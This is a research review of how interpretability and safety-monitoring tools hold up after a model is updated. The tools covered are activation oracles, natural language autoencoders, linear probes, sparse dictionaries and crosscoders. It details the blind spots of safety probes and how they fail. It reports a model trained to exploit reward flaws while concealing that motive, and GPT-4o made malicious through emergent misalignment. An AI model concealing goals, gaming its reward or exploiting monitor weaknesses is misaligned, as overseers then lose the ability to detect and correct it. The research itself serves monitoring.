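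Longer training may lead to more invented claims. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports such an increase during standard training on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, and proposes a different objective that limits it. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. Doing this for a short final phase of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but doing it throughout training made them vague.

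Bazzani and Mossing's NLA also passed a text-only control. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify an author's age group, the period of a book or a writer's native language. For almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text. The descriptions therefore brought out information that Qwen could not report from the text. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with such a model would gain less from the descriptions.

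### Oracles after the target model changes

Retraining an oracle on the fine-tuned model, instead of reusing the original oracle, can create a blind spot. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* tested this on versions of Qwen3-8B that gave hints about a secret word.

| Model used to train the oracle | Secret word named |
|---|---|
| Original model | 94% |
| Model with a different secret word | 71% |
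| Model with the same secret word | 35% |

A probe on the third oracle's own activations could still identify the word, so the information was present in the oracle but missing from its answer. The oracle often gave a different word with high confidence. All the oracles did worse, and the differences between them were smaller, when the target models also refused to discuss the secret.

*Activation oracles significantly underperform* (Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues) reports the same pattern in small OLMo models. An oracle trained on a model with a fixation on Italian food rarely detected that fixation in related models, but it did detect a fixation on submarines. An oracle trained on a submarine model did the reverse. The researchers suggest that an oracle learns to ignore a trait that is present in every training activation but never mentioned in a correct answer. They describe their experiment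 as a worst case, because the models already showed the trait fully when oracle training began.

Not every tool of this kind has this blind spot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built an NLA from a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and conceal this. The NLA's descriptions still mentioned the concealed motive, and sometimes named the fictitious study from which the model had learned about the flaws. Descriptions from an NLA trained at a later layer mentioned individual habits of the model but not the motive behind them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, but say they did not study this carefully.

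## Experiments on probes after the model changes

Probes are easier to test on an updated model than activation oracles are. Researchers run the same labeled prompts through both versions of the model and apply the same probe, so any change in AUROC must come from the model. The results of two such tests seem to conflict. Duan found that frozen probes often failed after light fine-tuning, while Tsatsos found that their performance barely dropped after much heavier training.

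### Quantization and LoRA

Duan studied routine changes that developers make to a model they already use. One is quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run, ideally without changing its answers. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so every weight is rounded to the nearest one.

Fine-tuning does aim to change the answers. A cheap and popular way to do it is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Instead of adjusting a large weight matrix *W* directly, training learns two thin matrices *B* and *A*, and the model then uses

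*W′* = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, so only 131,072 numbers need training. Developers call the pair an adapter, and can keep it separate or merge it into the model by permanently adding *BA* to *W*. QLoRA trains the adapter on top of a quantized model.

Duan trained probes on the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private data, and the unsafe prompts in XSTest. Duan calls the XSTest probe a refusal monitor because a model should refuse these prompts. The probes used the activation at the last token of the chat-formatted prompt. At each of six layers, Duan trained five probes on different subsamples of the data.

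The twelve updates were five kinds of quantization, three LoRA adapters (trained on general instructions, safety, and removing private data), merged versions of those adapters, and a QLoRA adapter trained on safety. Three of the quantized models were not available for Gemma, which left 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and subsample.

Before the full run, Duan set three criteria. A probe counted only if its original AUROC was at least 0.75. A loss of 0.05 or more in AUROC was a "big drop", and an AUROC below 0.70 after the update was an "operational failure".

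| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUROC | Lost at least 0.05 | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the method | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Quantizing a model barely affected its probes, but fine-tuning often damaged them. Merging an adapter made no difference, so the damage comes from the change in the weights, not from how the developer runs the adapter.

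The 2,520 combinations provide less evidence than their number suggests. The merged adapters are copies of the separate ones, so the grid contains only eight separately trained adapters, four for each model. The five subsamples also overlap. Duan's confidence interval for LoRA, 40% to 47%, is too narrow because it treats the combinations as independent. In another check, Duan trained the safety adapter three times with different random seeds, and the median change in AUROC varied by at most 0.024.

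### Some monitors are much more fragile than others

The next table gives the results for each monitor. The AUROC and recall columns are medians over 630 combinations.

| Monitor | Original AUROC | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Lost at least 0.05 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | 0.848 | −0.089 | −0.067 | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −0.100 | 36% |
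| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −0.117 | 21% |
| Refusal (XSTest) | 0.993 | −0.005 | −0.033 | 8% |

A third of these combinations involve quantized models, which account for only 16 of the 768 big drops, so the rates after fine-tuning alone are higher. They must be between 82% and 86% for private data and between 8% and 12% for refusal.

Part of the gap between monitors comes from the criterion, a 0.05 fall in AUROC. If scores are normally distributed, a probe that starts at an AUROC of 0.993 has to lose about 35% of its signal-to-noise ratio to meet this criterion, while one that starts at 0.848 has to lose only 19%. But the private-data probes were also more fragile when measured by signal-to-noise ratio. Their median loss of AUROC corresponds to a loss of about 31% in that ratio, compared with 8% for the refusal probes.

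The high-stakes monitor's AUROC fell by only 0.014, but its recall fell by 0.117. The same normal model predicts a similar drop in recall, from about 75% to 62% at a 1% false-positive rate, when AUROC falls from 0.983 to 0.969. For harmful requests, the normal model predicts that recall will fall by 0.10, which is what Duan measured. A private-data probe with an AUROC of 0.85 would catch only about 19% of positives at the same false-positive rate, so it had less recall to lose.

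However, the recall figures are noisy. Most of the test sets contained about 150 benign prompts, so one or two prompts determined where the 1% threshold fell.

Duan suggests that private-data probes are fragile because they detect a narrow property, the presence of specific personal details in otherwise similar text. The model may represent this property along directions in which activations vary little, which fine-tuning can easily disturb. Two of the seven fine-tuned conditions also trained the model on text with private data, but that can't fully explain the fragility, because in a smaller set of tests these probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 under each of three fine-tunes, including safety training. The probes for harmful requests lost only 0.017 under the privacy fine-tune.

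### Does the signal survive?

To check whether the updated models still represented each property, Duan trained new probes in 42 combinations. These recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so in most cases the signal was still present but had moved. Duan could therefore also test repairs that need no new labels and a method for predicting which probes will fail.

Further training can even make a property easier to detect. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compares new truth probes on the base version of OLMo-3 with new ones on later versions, trained further to follow instructions and match human preferences. The probes made fewer errors on the later versions, regardless of how many labeled examples they learned from.

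Duan's main results cover only probes applied to the prompt. In 12 combinations, Duan also tested probes applied to the model's response, and these lost more AUROC than the prompt probes (0.082 compared with 0.030). Monitors for deception or sabotage usually have to examine responses, so the benchmark may understate how much they degrade.

### Distilled and chat versions of a base model

Tsatsos tested larger changes to the model. Developers usually release a base model, which only predicts text, and then train it into a chat model. Each of the four base models in this test had two successors: a chat model and a distilled model, which DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples produced with its reasoning model R1. Tsatsos trained probes on the base models with XSTest and applied them unchanged to both successors.

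The angles in the table show how far the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt turned.

| Base model | AUROC on the base model | Change on the distilled model | Angle | Change on the chat model | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
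| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

On OR-Bench, which the probes were not trained on, the changes in AUROC ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The size of these changes could not be predicted from the angle, for the geometric reasons that the theory predicts. Distillation rotated the safety direction about as much as it rotated 38 other directions, which Tsatsos built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How".

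New probes trained on the successors scored 0.006 to 0.033 higher in AUROC than the frozen ones, so the frozen probes did lose some performance. Their own AUROC doesn't show this loss because the successors separate safe from unsafe prompts better than the base models do. The test set is also small, and the confidence interval for one distilled model includes a loss of 0.045. The results therefore rule out a collapse, but AUROC may still have declined modestly.

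Tsatsos also tested probes on models trained further by reinforcement learning alone. The models' activations barely changed, and the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos draws no conclusion about reinforcement learning in general, because these results don't show whether the probes would still work after a larger change.

The probes weren't good filters, even though their AUROC was stable. At their default threshold, the probes on the base models flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but aren't, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the OR-Bench prompts. The ranking of prompts had hardly changed, so most of the increase must come from scores rising above the fixed threshold.

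Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, found less consistent transfer from base to chat models. Their probes predict a number the model would give, such as the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. The only input is a neutral sentence, "This document describes" followed by the occupation's name. They trained the probes on three base models' answers. The chat versions usually refuse such questions, so the researchers used jailbreaks to get answers to compare with the probes' predictions.

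For many questions about countries and occupations, the base-model probes did about as well as probes trained on the chat models. They often did much worse for political figures and invented names, though the chat-model probes also did poorly in many of those cases. A chat model may also give a different answer from its base model, so a failed prediction can mean that the answer has changed, even if the probe still works.

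### Why the results differ

Duan and Tsatsos disagree partly because they used different tasks. Tsatsos trained probes only on XSTest, the dataset behind the most stable of Duan's four monitors. Duan's results would also have shown much less change if they had covered only that monitor.

But fine-tuning can make XSTest probes worse. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos repeated this part of Duan's experiment on two Qwen2.5 chat models, using the same six layers and token. They fine-tuned the models on only 256 or 512 examples, half of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. On average, ordinary probes lost 0.08 to 0.10 in AUROC on the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.05 to 0.08 on the 7-billion-parameter model. The amount of training data is evidently a poor guide to the size of the loss, since Tsatsos's distilled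 models had learned from 800,000 examples and the largest loss there was 0.011.

The replication also weakens Duan's conclusion that QLoRA is especially harmful. Duan averaged the LoRA results over three kinds of training data but trained the QLoRA adapter only on safety data. Bakker and Louizos used the same data for both methods and found that QLoRA was not consistently worse. On the 7-billion-parameter model with 256 examples, probes lost 0.048 after QLoRA and 0.081 after LoRA.

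Results for probes that detect harmful requests conflict in a similar way. Duan trained such probes on WildGuardMix, and 36% of the combinations lost at least 0.05. Shire and Kim used WildGuardMix and one other dataset to test probes on publicly released updates, and AUROC hardly changed. They also trained nine LoRA adapters on Mistral-7B, with the same rank as Duan's, and none lowered the average AUROC of their main probes by as much as 0.05. Neither the task nor the type of update can fully explain the difference, so the remaining candidate is the design of the probes.

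The experiments differ in which tokens' activations they use. Duan and Bakker and Louizos used only the activation at the last token, where the model is about to begin its answer. Fine-tuning that changes the answer might well change this activation most. Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens, and Shire and Kim averaged them over the whole prompt or the whole user message. Tsatsos also gave the models raw text, while Duan used the chat format.

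The choice of layer also matters. Duan reported results from six fixed layers, regardless of how well probes worked there, whereas Tsatsos chose the layer that worked best on the original model, as did Shire and Kim. Shire and Kim found losses of up to 0.106 at other layers, and up to 0.157 with weaker regularization, the penalty that keeps a probe's weights small. But when Tsatsos checked every layer with a simpler classifier, the largest loss was only 0.030, so layer choice doesn't fully explain the differences between the studies.

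Shire and Kim also used far more training data, with 3,200 prompts per probe, compared with at most about 600 in Duan's experiment and 400 in Tsatsos's main test. These experiments don't show which difference matters most. A developer can't assume that a probe will still work after an update just because someone else's probe for the same property did.

### What happens to a fixed threshold

Both sides of this comparison rely mainly on AUROC. Duan's recall figures use a threshold that was reset for each model, while Shire and Kim kept the threshold that flagged 1% of benign prompts on the original model.

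The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons where the original model was a base model and the update was usually its chat version. In another nine comparisons, most of them between successive chat models or successive stages of training, the rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The prompt format also differed between the two groups, so updates to chat models are not necessarily safer. Shire and Kim do cite an independent experiment with a similar pattern, in which updates to a chat-trained model moved the threshold less than updates to a base model.

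The case where the false-positive rate fell is more dangerous. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the probe went from catching 74% of harmful prompts to catching 37%, while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. An operator might even have seen the drop in false alarms as an improvement.

An update can also make a monitor unusable by causing it to flag too many safe prompts. One of Shire and Kim's probes for Mistral-7B flagged 5% of XSTest's safe prompts on the base model and 48% on the chat model.

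The content of the training data affected the threshold more than the length of training did. With adapters trained for 25 steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target after training on general instructions and 21 times after training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. After 100 steps, the figures were 1.4 and 10. The safety training moved the average benign activation nearly perpendicular to the probe's direction, with a cosine of about 0.04. But the movement was large enough that its small component along the probe's direction raised the share of harmful prompts flagged by 27 percentage points after 25 steps. Benign prompts' scores rose too, causing the false positives.

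### Probes based on distances to shared examples

All these updates start from the model the probe was trained on. Moving a probe to an unrelated model, with its own coordinate system, is harder. Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activations both contain 4,096 numbers. On trivia questions, the probes performed at chance.

Their solution is to describe each activation by its distances to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. Every model processes the same anchor texts *a*₁ to *a*<sub>k</sub>. If *h*(*x*) is a model's activation for a text *x*, the new description of *x* is the list of angles

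*r<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) = arccos( *h*(*x*)·*h*(*a<sub>i</sub>*) / (‖*h*(*x*)‖ ‖*h*(*a<sub>i</sub>*)‖) ).

Suppose that in one model the text has the activation (1, 0) and two anchors have (1, 1) and (0, 1), so the angles between the text and the anchors are 45 and 90 degrees. A second model might have the same activations rotated by 90 degrees, so that the text has (0, 1) and the anchors have (−1, 1) and (−1, 0). The angles are still 45 and 90 degrees. An ordinary probe with weights (1, 0) would score the text 1 in the first model and 0 in the second, but a probe trained on the angles would give the same score in both.

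Models also differ in their number of layers, so Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one long vector before they calculate the angles. The list has one number per anchor (300 or 600 in their experiments), whatever the size of the model. To use a probe on a new model, they need no labels and only have to run the anchor texts through it.

They trained probes on pools of four or six models and tested them on each model in turn. When several models could supply the probe, they picked the one whose probe worked best on the other models in the pool, without using labels from the model being tested. The trivia probes in the table predict the correct answer to a two-choice question, and the probe in the last row predicts whether a partly written solution to a mathematics problem will end up correct. The last column shows how much of the anchored probe's AUROC above 0.5 remained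 after it was moved to another model.

| Task | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe from another model | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 100% |
| SciQ (science) | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 | 59% |
| BeaverTails (unsafe answers) | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 | 81% |
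| Toxic-chat (unsafe answers) | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 | 90% |
| MATH-500 (correct solutions) | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88% |

The paper's headline result is that transferred probes keep at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC when averaged over each group of tasks. Some individual tasks fall below that figure. Losses were also larger at a strict threshold. On the mathematics problems, recall at a 10% false-positive rate fell from 49% to 39%.

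Most of the loss on TruthfulQA came from one model, Llama-3.2-3B, which answered the fewest of these questions correctly. Probes trained on other models all performed near chance on it, although a probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself worked well. Probes generally transferred less well to models that were poor at the task, possibly because a weak model groups questions differently from stronger models, even if it encodes something about the right answer.

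Transferred probes can fail for reasons other than low accuracy. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model outside the original pool, transferred trivia probes did very well, but the transferred mathematics probe scored 0.524, close to chance. A new mathematics probe trained on GPT-OSS scored 0.787. Success on one task is therefore weak evidence that a probe for another task will transfer to the same model.

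Bakker and Louizos also included anchored probes in their fine-tuning test on XSTest. Here they joined only the six layers from Duan's benchmark and kept the anchors' activations from the original model. On the 7-billion-parameter model, these probes lost 0.001 to 0.012, compared with 0.05 to 0.08 for ordinary probes. On the 3-billion-parameter model, they lost 0.033 to 0.042, compared with 0.08 to 0.10.

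Much of the benefit may come from combining layers rather than from the anchors, because anchored probes limited to a single layer lost up to 0.13 on the larger model, more than ordinary probes did. The experiment did not include an ordinary probe that combines the same six layers, which would have separated the effect of the anchors from that of combining layers. The combined anchored probes also started at an AUROC of 0.993 or higher, so their small losses may hide larger losses of separation between the classes.

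## Experiments on sparse dictionaries after the model changes

Training a sparse dictionary takes far more data than training a probe, often hundreds of millions of tokens or more, so researchers would like to reuse one dictionary for every version of a model. Many have tried reusing one between a base model and the chat model trained from it, since this is a very common update.

### From base model to chat model

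In 2024, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained one dictionary on the base version of Mistral-7B and another on the chat version. They replaced the chat model's activations at a middle layer with each dictionary's reconstructions and measured the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. The usual score is

loss recovered = (*L*<sub>zero</sub> − *L*<sub>dictionary</sub>) / (*L*<sub>zero</sub> − *L*<sub>normal</sub>),

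where *L*<sub>zero</sub> is the loss after setting the activations to zero. The chat model's normal loss was 1.70, and zeroing the activations raised it to 10.37. With the base model's dictionary it was 1.80, and with the chat model's own dictionary 1.78. The scores were 98.85% and 99.01%.

These percentages make the dictionaries look more alike than they are. Zeroing an activation damages the model so much that any reasonable reconstruction looks good by comparison. The base dictionary explained 60.9% of the variance in the chat model's activations, while the chat dictionary explained 69.2%. The base dictionary also used more active features per token, 126 instead of 101.

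The comparison leaves out a few activations with extremely large norms, mostly at newlines and at the token that marks the start of a text. They make up less than 1% of activations, but including them cut the base dictionary's explained variance to 32.2%. Fine-tuning the dictionary on 5 million tokens raised this to 65.4%, close to the 69.4% of a dictionary trained from scratch on 800 million. The base dictionary for another model, Gemma v1 2B, did not transfer to the chat version at all, probably because chat training changed that model's weights more than usual.

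The kind of text also mattered, since even the chat dictionary explained only 54.4% of the variance on the chat model's own replies. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of the text and the model separately, using dictionaries they trained on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at three layers each. Switching from web text to chat text increased the unexplained variance by about 5%. Also switching from the base model to the chat model added only 2% to 3%, so most of the total increase of 7% to 8% came from the change of text.

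The Qwen dictionaries lost very little in either step. The researchers suggest that Qwen's base models had already learned from many conversations.

### Feature drift

A dictionary might transfer well because chat training hardly changes the activations. To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran the same text through each model before and after chat training and kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, typically 13% to 17% of tokens. On these tokens, the dictionary's squared error on the chat model's activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations. Each activation has 100 active features, and the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them, or 10% to 50% of the features active in either model.

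Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. They say the chat model mostly uses the base model's features, but that these now activate on different inputs or with different strengths.

The error measure is weak evidence for this because a dictionary can easily score well without capturing anything special about the chat model. If two activations have the same length and a cosine below 0.9, the squared distance between them is more than 20% of their squared length, so a dictionary with an ordinary error of 10% would score below 0.5.

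The better evidence comes from an experiment on refusal in Gemma-2-2B. Earlier researchers had found a direction that controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Galichin and colleagues tried to rebuild it from the 64 features of the base dictionary whose strength in the chat model rose most on harmful requests. The rebuilt direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the original. But removing it from the chat model's activations reduced the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the original direction did. Adding the rebuilt direction made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests.

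A repeat of the experiment used the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests in the base model. Only five of these were also in the original set. Removing the combination of these 64 features left about 70% of responses safe, and adding it caused refusals less than 5% of the time.

The base dictionary therefore contains directions that control a behavior the base model doesn't have. The amount of feature drift is less certain because the base model received the requests in a different format, which could also have changed which features were active.

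### Five generations of training on a model's own text

Gupte and colleagues tested frozen dictionaries across repeated model updates, rather than a single update such as chat training. They followed the dictionaries through five generations of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, training each generation on about 5 million tokens generated by the previous one. Since any further training changes a model, they also trained a control lineage on the same amount of real text. They define damage as how much worse a dictionary does on the self-trained model than on the control model of the same generation.

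The self-trained models became much worse at predicting real text. By the fifth generation, the perplexity of the self-trained Pythia model was 2.13 times the control's, and Gemma's was 1.46 times its control's. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

The frozen Pythia dictionaries got steadily worse too. Reconstruction error rose, explained variance fell, and the number of active features moved further from the control's. This happened with dictionaries of 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 features and with three designs, and the largest dictionary degraded most. In Gemma, the degradation was small at layer 5, moderate at layer 12, and large and still growing at layer 19.

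Gupte and colleagues then fine-tuned the original dictionary on each generation's activations. This removed most of the reconstruction damage in both models. Much of the damage therefore came from using an outdated dictionary, and adapting the dictionary could avoid it.

To test whether individual features were still useful, they trained probes on 35 classification tasks, such as identifying a person's profession or a news story's topic. Each probe used either all of the dictionary's features or only the best one, two or five.

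In Pythia, probes limited to a few features did increasingly worse than the control's probes, and fine-tuning the dictionary did not fix this. Probes on a single feature lost the most, while probes on all the features lost almost nothing. The information was still there but spread across more features, which is consistent with the change-of-basis argument. In Gemma, a similar loss at the middle layer mostly disappeared after fine-tuning.

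Another test checks whether researchers can use features to remove a bias. They train a classifier to identify professions from biographies in which profession and gender always coincide, so it relies on both. They then delete the features most associated with gender and measure how much the classifier improves on biographies without that correlation. In the fifth generation of Pythia, the deletions helped less than in the control for most numbers of deleted features, and fine-tuning the dictionary did not reliably help. But in a related test, deleting the features for one class caused little consistent damage to classifiers for other classes in either model.

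The damage scores exclude staleness caused by ordinary training, which affects the control equally and cancels out, so a score of zero doesn't mean that the frozen dictionary still fits. Training only on a model's own text is harsher than most real updates. Each lineage comes from a single training run, so it is unknown how much the results would vary between runs. Gemma's smaller changes may partly be an artifact of its low-precision training arithmetic, which can round small weight updates to zero.

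### Quantization

Quantization hardly affected frozen probes, but individual dictionary features are more sensitive. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) rounded the weights of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B to between 8 and 4 bits. Duan ran the same text through the original and rounded models, applied the same frozen dictionary to both, and correlated each feature's strength in the original model with its strength in the rounded one. A feature "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9.

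| Bits per weight | Pythia: features surviving | Pythia: change in perplexity | Gemma: features surviving | Gemma: change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | +71.2% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | +371.1% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

Most of the features lost at 6 and 7 bits were only partly degraded, with correlations between 0.5 and 0.9. The survival rate depends heavily on the correlation cutoff. For Pythia at 6 bits, it is 80% at a cutoff of 0.8 and 44% at 0.95.

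Duan's main conclusion is that perplexity can miss this damage, since Gemma's perplexity improved at 7 bits while nearly a fifth of its features degraded. But Gemma's perplexity was strangely high even before any rounding, at 459, compared with about 68 for Pythia, which has a thirtieth of the parameters. A second method of evaluation gave 46 for Gemma, still very high for a model of this size, and again showed an improvement at 7 bits. Something in the set-up may have disturbed the model, in which case the improvement is weak evidence about normal use. In Pythia, perplexity got worse at every step, although the 2.3% increase at 7 bits would be easy to dismiss.

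Rounding each weight to the nearest value is also cruder than the methods developers often use, so more features may survive in real 4-bit models.

Features that never become very strong are the most vulnerable. At 6 bits, 5% of the Gemma features in the quarter with the lowest peak strength survived, compared with 92% in the quarter with the highest. Pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, damaged largely the same features. Researchers can therefore estimate which features are at risk before they compress a model.

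### Model change or measurement error

When a frozen dictionary shows that a feature has changed, the model may have changed what it represents, or it may represent the same thing in a slightly different way that the dictionary no longer measures correctly.

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) attributes such changes to the model. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on logical inference, mathematics, safety and tool use, and took the dictionaries from Gemma Scope 2, a public collection that Google trained on the Gemma 3 models. After fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of logical inference, the activations at layer 22 still had an average cosine similarity of 0.960 with those of the original model, but the cosine similarity between the feature strengths was only 0.557. At layer 7, the figures were 0.996 and 0.874.

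Chopra argues that because the dictionary stayed the same, the features show a real change that is not visible in the raw activations. *From Weights to Features* (2026) also treats a frozen dictionary as a "fixed coordinate system" for measuring how training changes a model.

Even a fixed dictionary may not measure changes in proportion to their size. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries set a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and fine-tuning changes the values of four features from (1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9) to (0.9, 1.1, 1.1, 0.9). The cosine similarity between these lists is 0.99. Applying the threshold turns them into (1.1, 1.1, 0, 0) and (0, 1.1, 1.1, 0), which have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

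Part of Chopra's drop to 0.557 could come from this effect. Adding random noise of the same size to the original activations would show how much. Chopra also found that every fine-tuning task disrupted some unrelated features, which might be a side effect of the training or another result of the threshold. The same doubt applies to the low feature overlap in Galichin and colleagues' experiment. It also applies to Duan's degraded features, since a small disturbance can switch weak features on or off most easily.

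Interventions can help resolve the ambiguity. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on narrow bad data, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance, makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied this with a dictionary of 2.1 million features trained on the GPT-4o base model. They applied the dictionary unchanged to the chat version, before and after the harmful fine-tuning.

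The researchers selected the 1,000 features whose average strength had risen most after fine-tuning on a set of 44 prompts. They then steered the model with each feature by adding its direction to the activations, and checked the answers. The ten features with the strongest effect included several related to sarcasm and one for a "toxic persona", which activates on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

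In the main experiments, the increase in the toxic feature's strength perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones. The feature also grew stronger when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, a level at which the ordinary evaluation still detected no misalignment.

Steering shows that the feature's direction still affects the updated model's behavior, but it doesn't test whether the dictionary measures the feature's strength correctly. The close match between the feature's strength and misalignment across many models is better evidence that the measurement is accurate. Neither result provides much evidence about the roughly two million features that the researchers did not steer. They describe this as a relatively easy case because the fine-tuning was brief and they already knew which behavior to look for. They suggest that longer fine-tuning may require crosscoders.

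### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on two models together. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced it in a preliminary note, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder uses both models' activations to compute one strength *f<sub>j</sub>* for each feature *j*. Each feature has two directions, *d<sub>j</sub>*<sup>base</sup> for reconstructing the base model's activations and *d<sub>j</sub>*<sup>chat</sup> for the chat model's. If chat training only rotates a concept's direction, the crosscoder can represent the concept as one feature with two different directions, whereas a frozen dictionary might show a change.

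If only the chat model has a concept, the base direction should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

Δ<sub>j</sub> = ½ · [1 + (‖*d<sub>j</sub>*<sup>chat</sup>‖ − ‖*d<sub>j</sub>*<sup>base</sup>‖) / max(‖*d<sub>j</sub>*<sup>chat</sup>‖, ‖*d<sub>j</sub>*<sup>base</sup>‖)].

A value near 0.5 means that both models share the feature, and a value near 1 means that it appears to be "chat-only". Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many features with values near 1 are in both models. The cause is the penalty that keeps the original crosscoder sparse, which is proportional to

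*f<sub>j</sub>* · (‖*d<sub>j</sub>*<sup>base</sup>‖ + ‖*d<sub>j</sub>*<sup>chat</sup>‖).

The penalty can erase a weak but real direction. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 0.1 to the base model's activation whenever *f<sub>j</sub>* is 1, and the penalty has a weight of 0.25. Leaving the vector out causes a squared error of 0.1², or 0.01. Reconstructing it fully adds a penalty of 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.025, so training sets the base direction to zero. If the concept is much stronger in the chat model, it then appears to exist only there.

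The penalty also doesn't discourage duplicates, because it is the same whether a shared feature is kept whole or split into a base-only and a chat-only feature that always activate together. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with identical directions in the two models.

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues measured how much of each chat-only feature was present in the base model's reconstruction and in the part that the reconstruction missed. In a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 chat-only features failed this test. They then replaced the penalty with a limit on the number of active features, so that a duplicate takes up a place another feature could use. The new crosscoder found fewer chat-only features, but most of them passed. They included features for false information, personal questions and several triggers for refusal.

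Crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake of overestimating how much two models share. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares two models with different architectures and concludes that standard crosscoder training does this when the models' activations differ substantially. Features that do belong to only one model can be hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that these features tend to be active on many tokens and to mix several concepts.

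One remedy, which *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses as a baseline, is to reserve about 10% of the features for what the models have in common. These features have the same direction in both models and a weaker sparsity constraint, which leaves the other features free to represent differences. Other researchers instead reserve separate features for each model, but *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports that many of these features still represent shared concepts.

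In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues fine-tune the original model's dictionary instead of using joint training, then examine how its features change. Gupte and colleagues' results suggest caution in interpreting these changes, because fine-tuning a dictionary may itself rearrange the features.

Even a perfectly trained crosscoder would have trouble with feature drift, since it computes only one strength per feature for both models. Suppose a base model represents danger only when a text describes an accident, and the chat model also does so when a user asks for something harmful. The crosscoder can't make the same feature active for the chat model and inactive for the base model on that request. It would probably need a second, chat-only feature, which would make the chat model's wider use of the danger concept look like a new concept.

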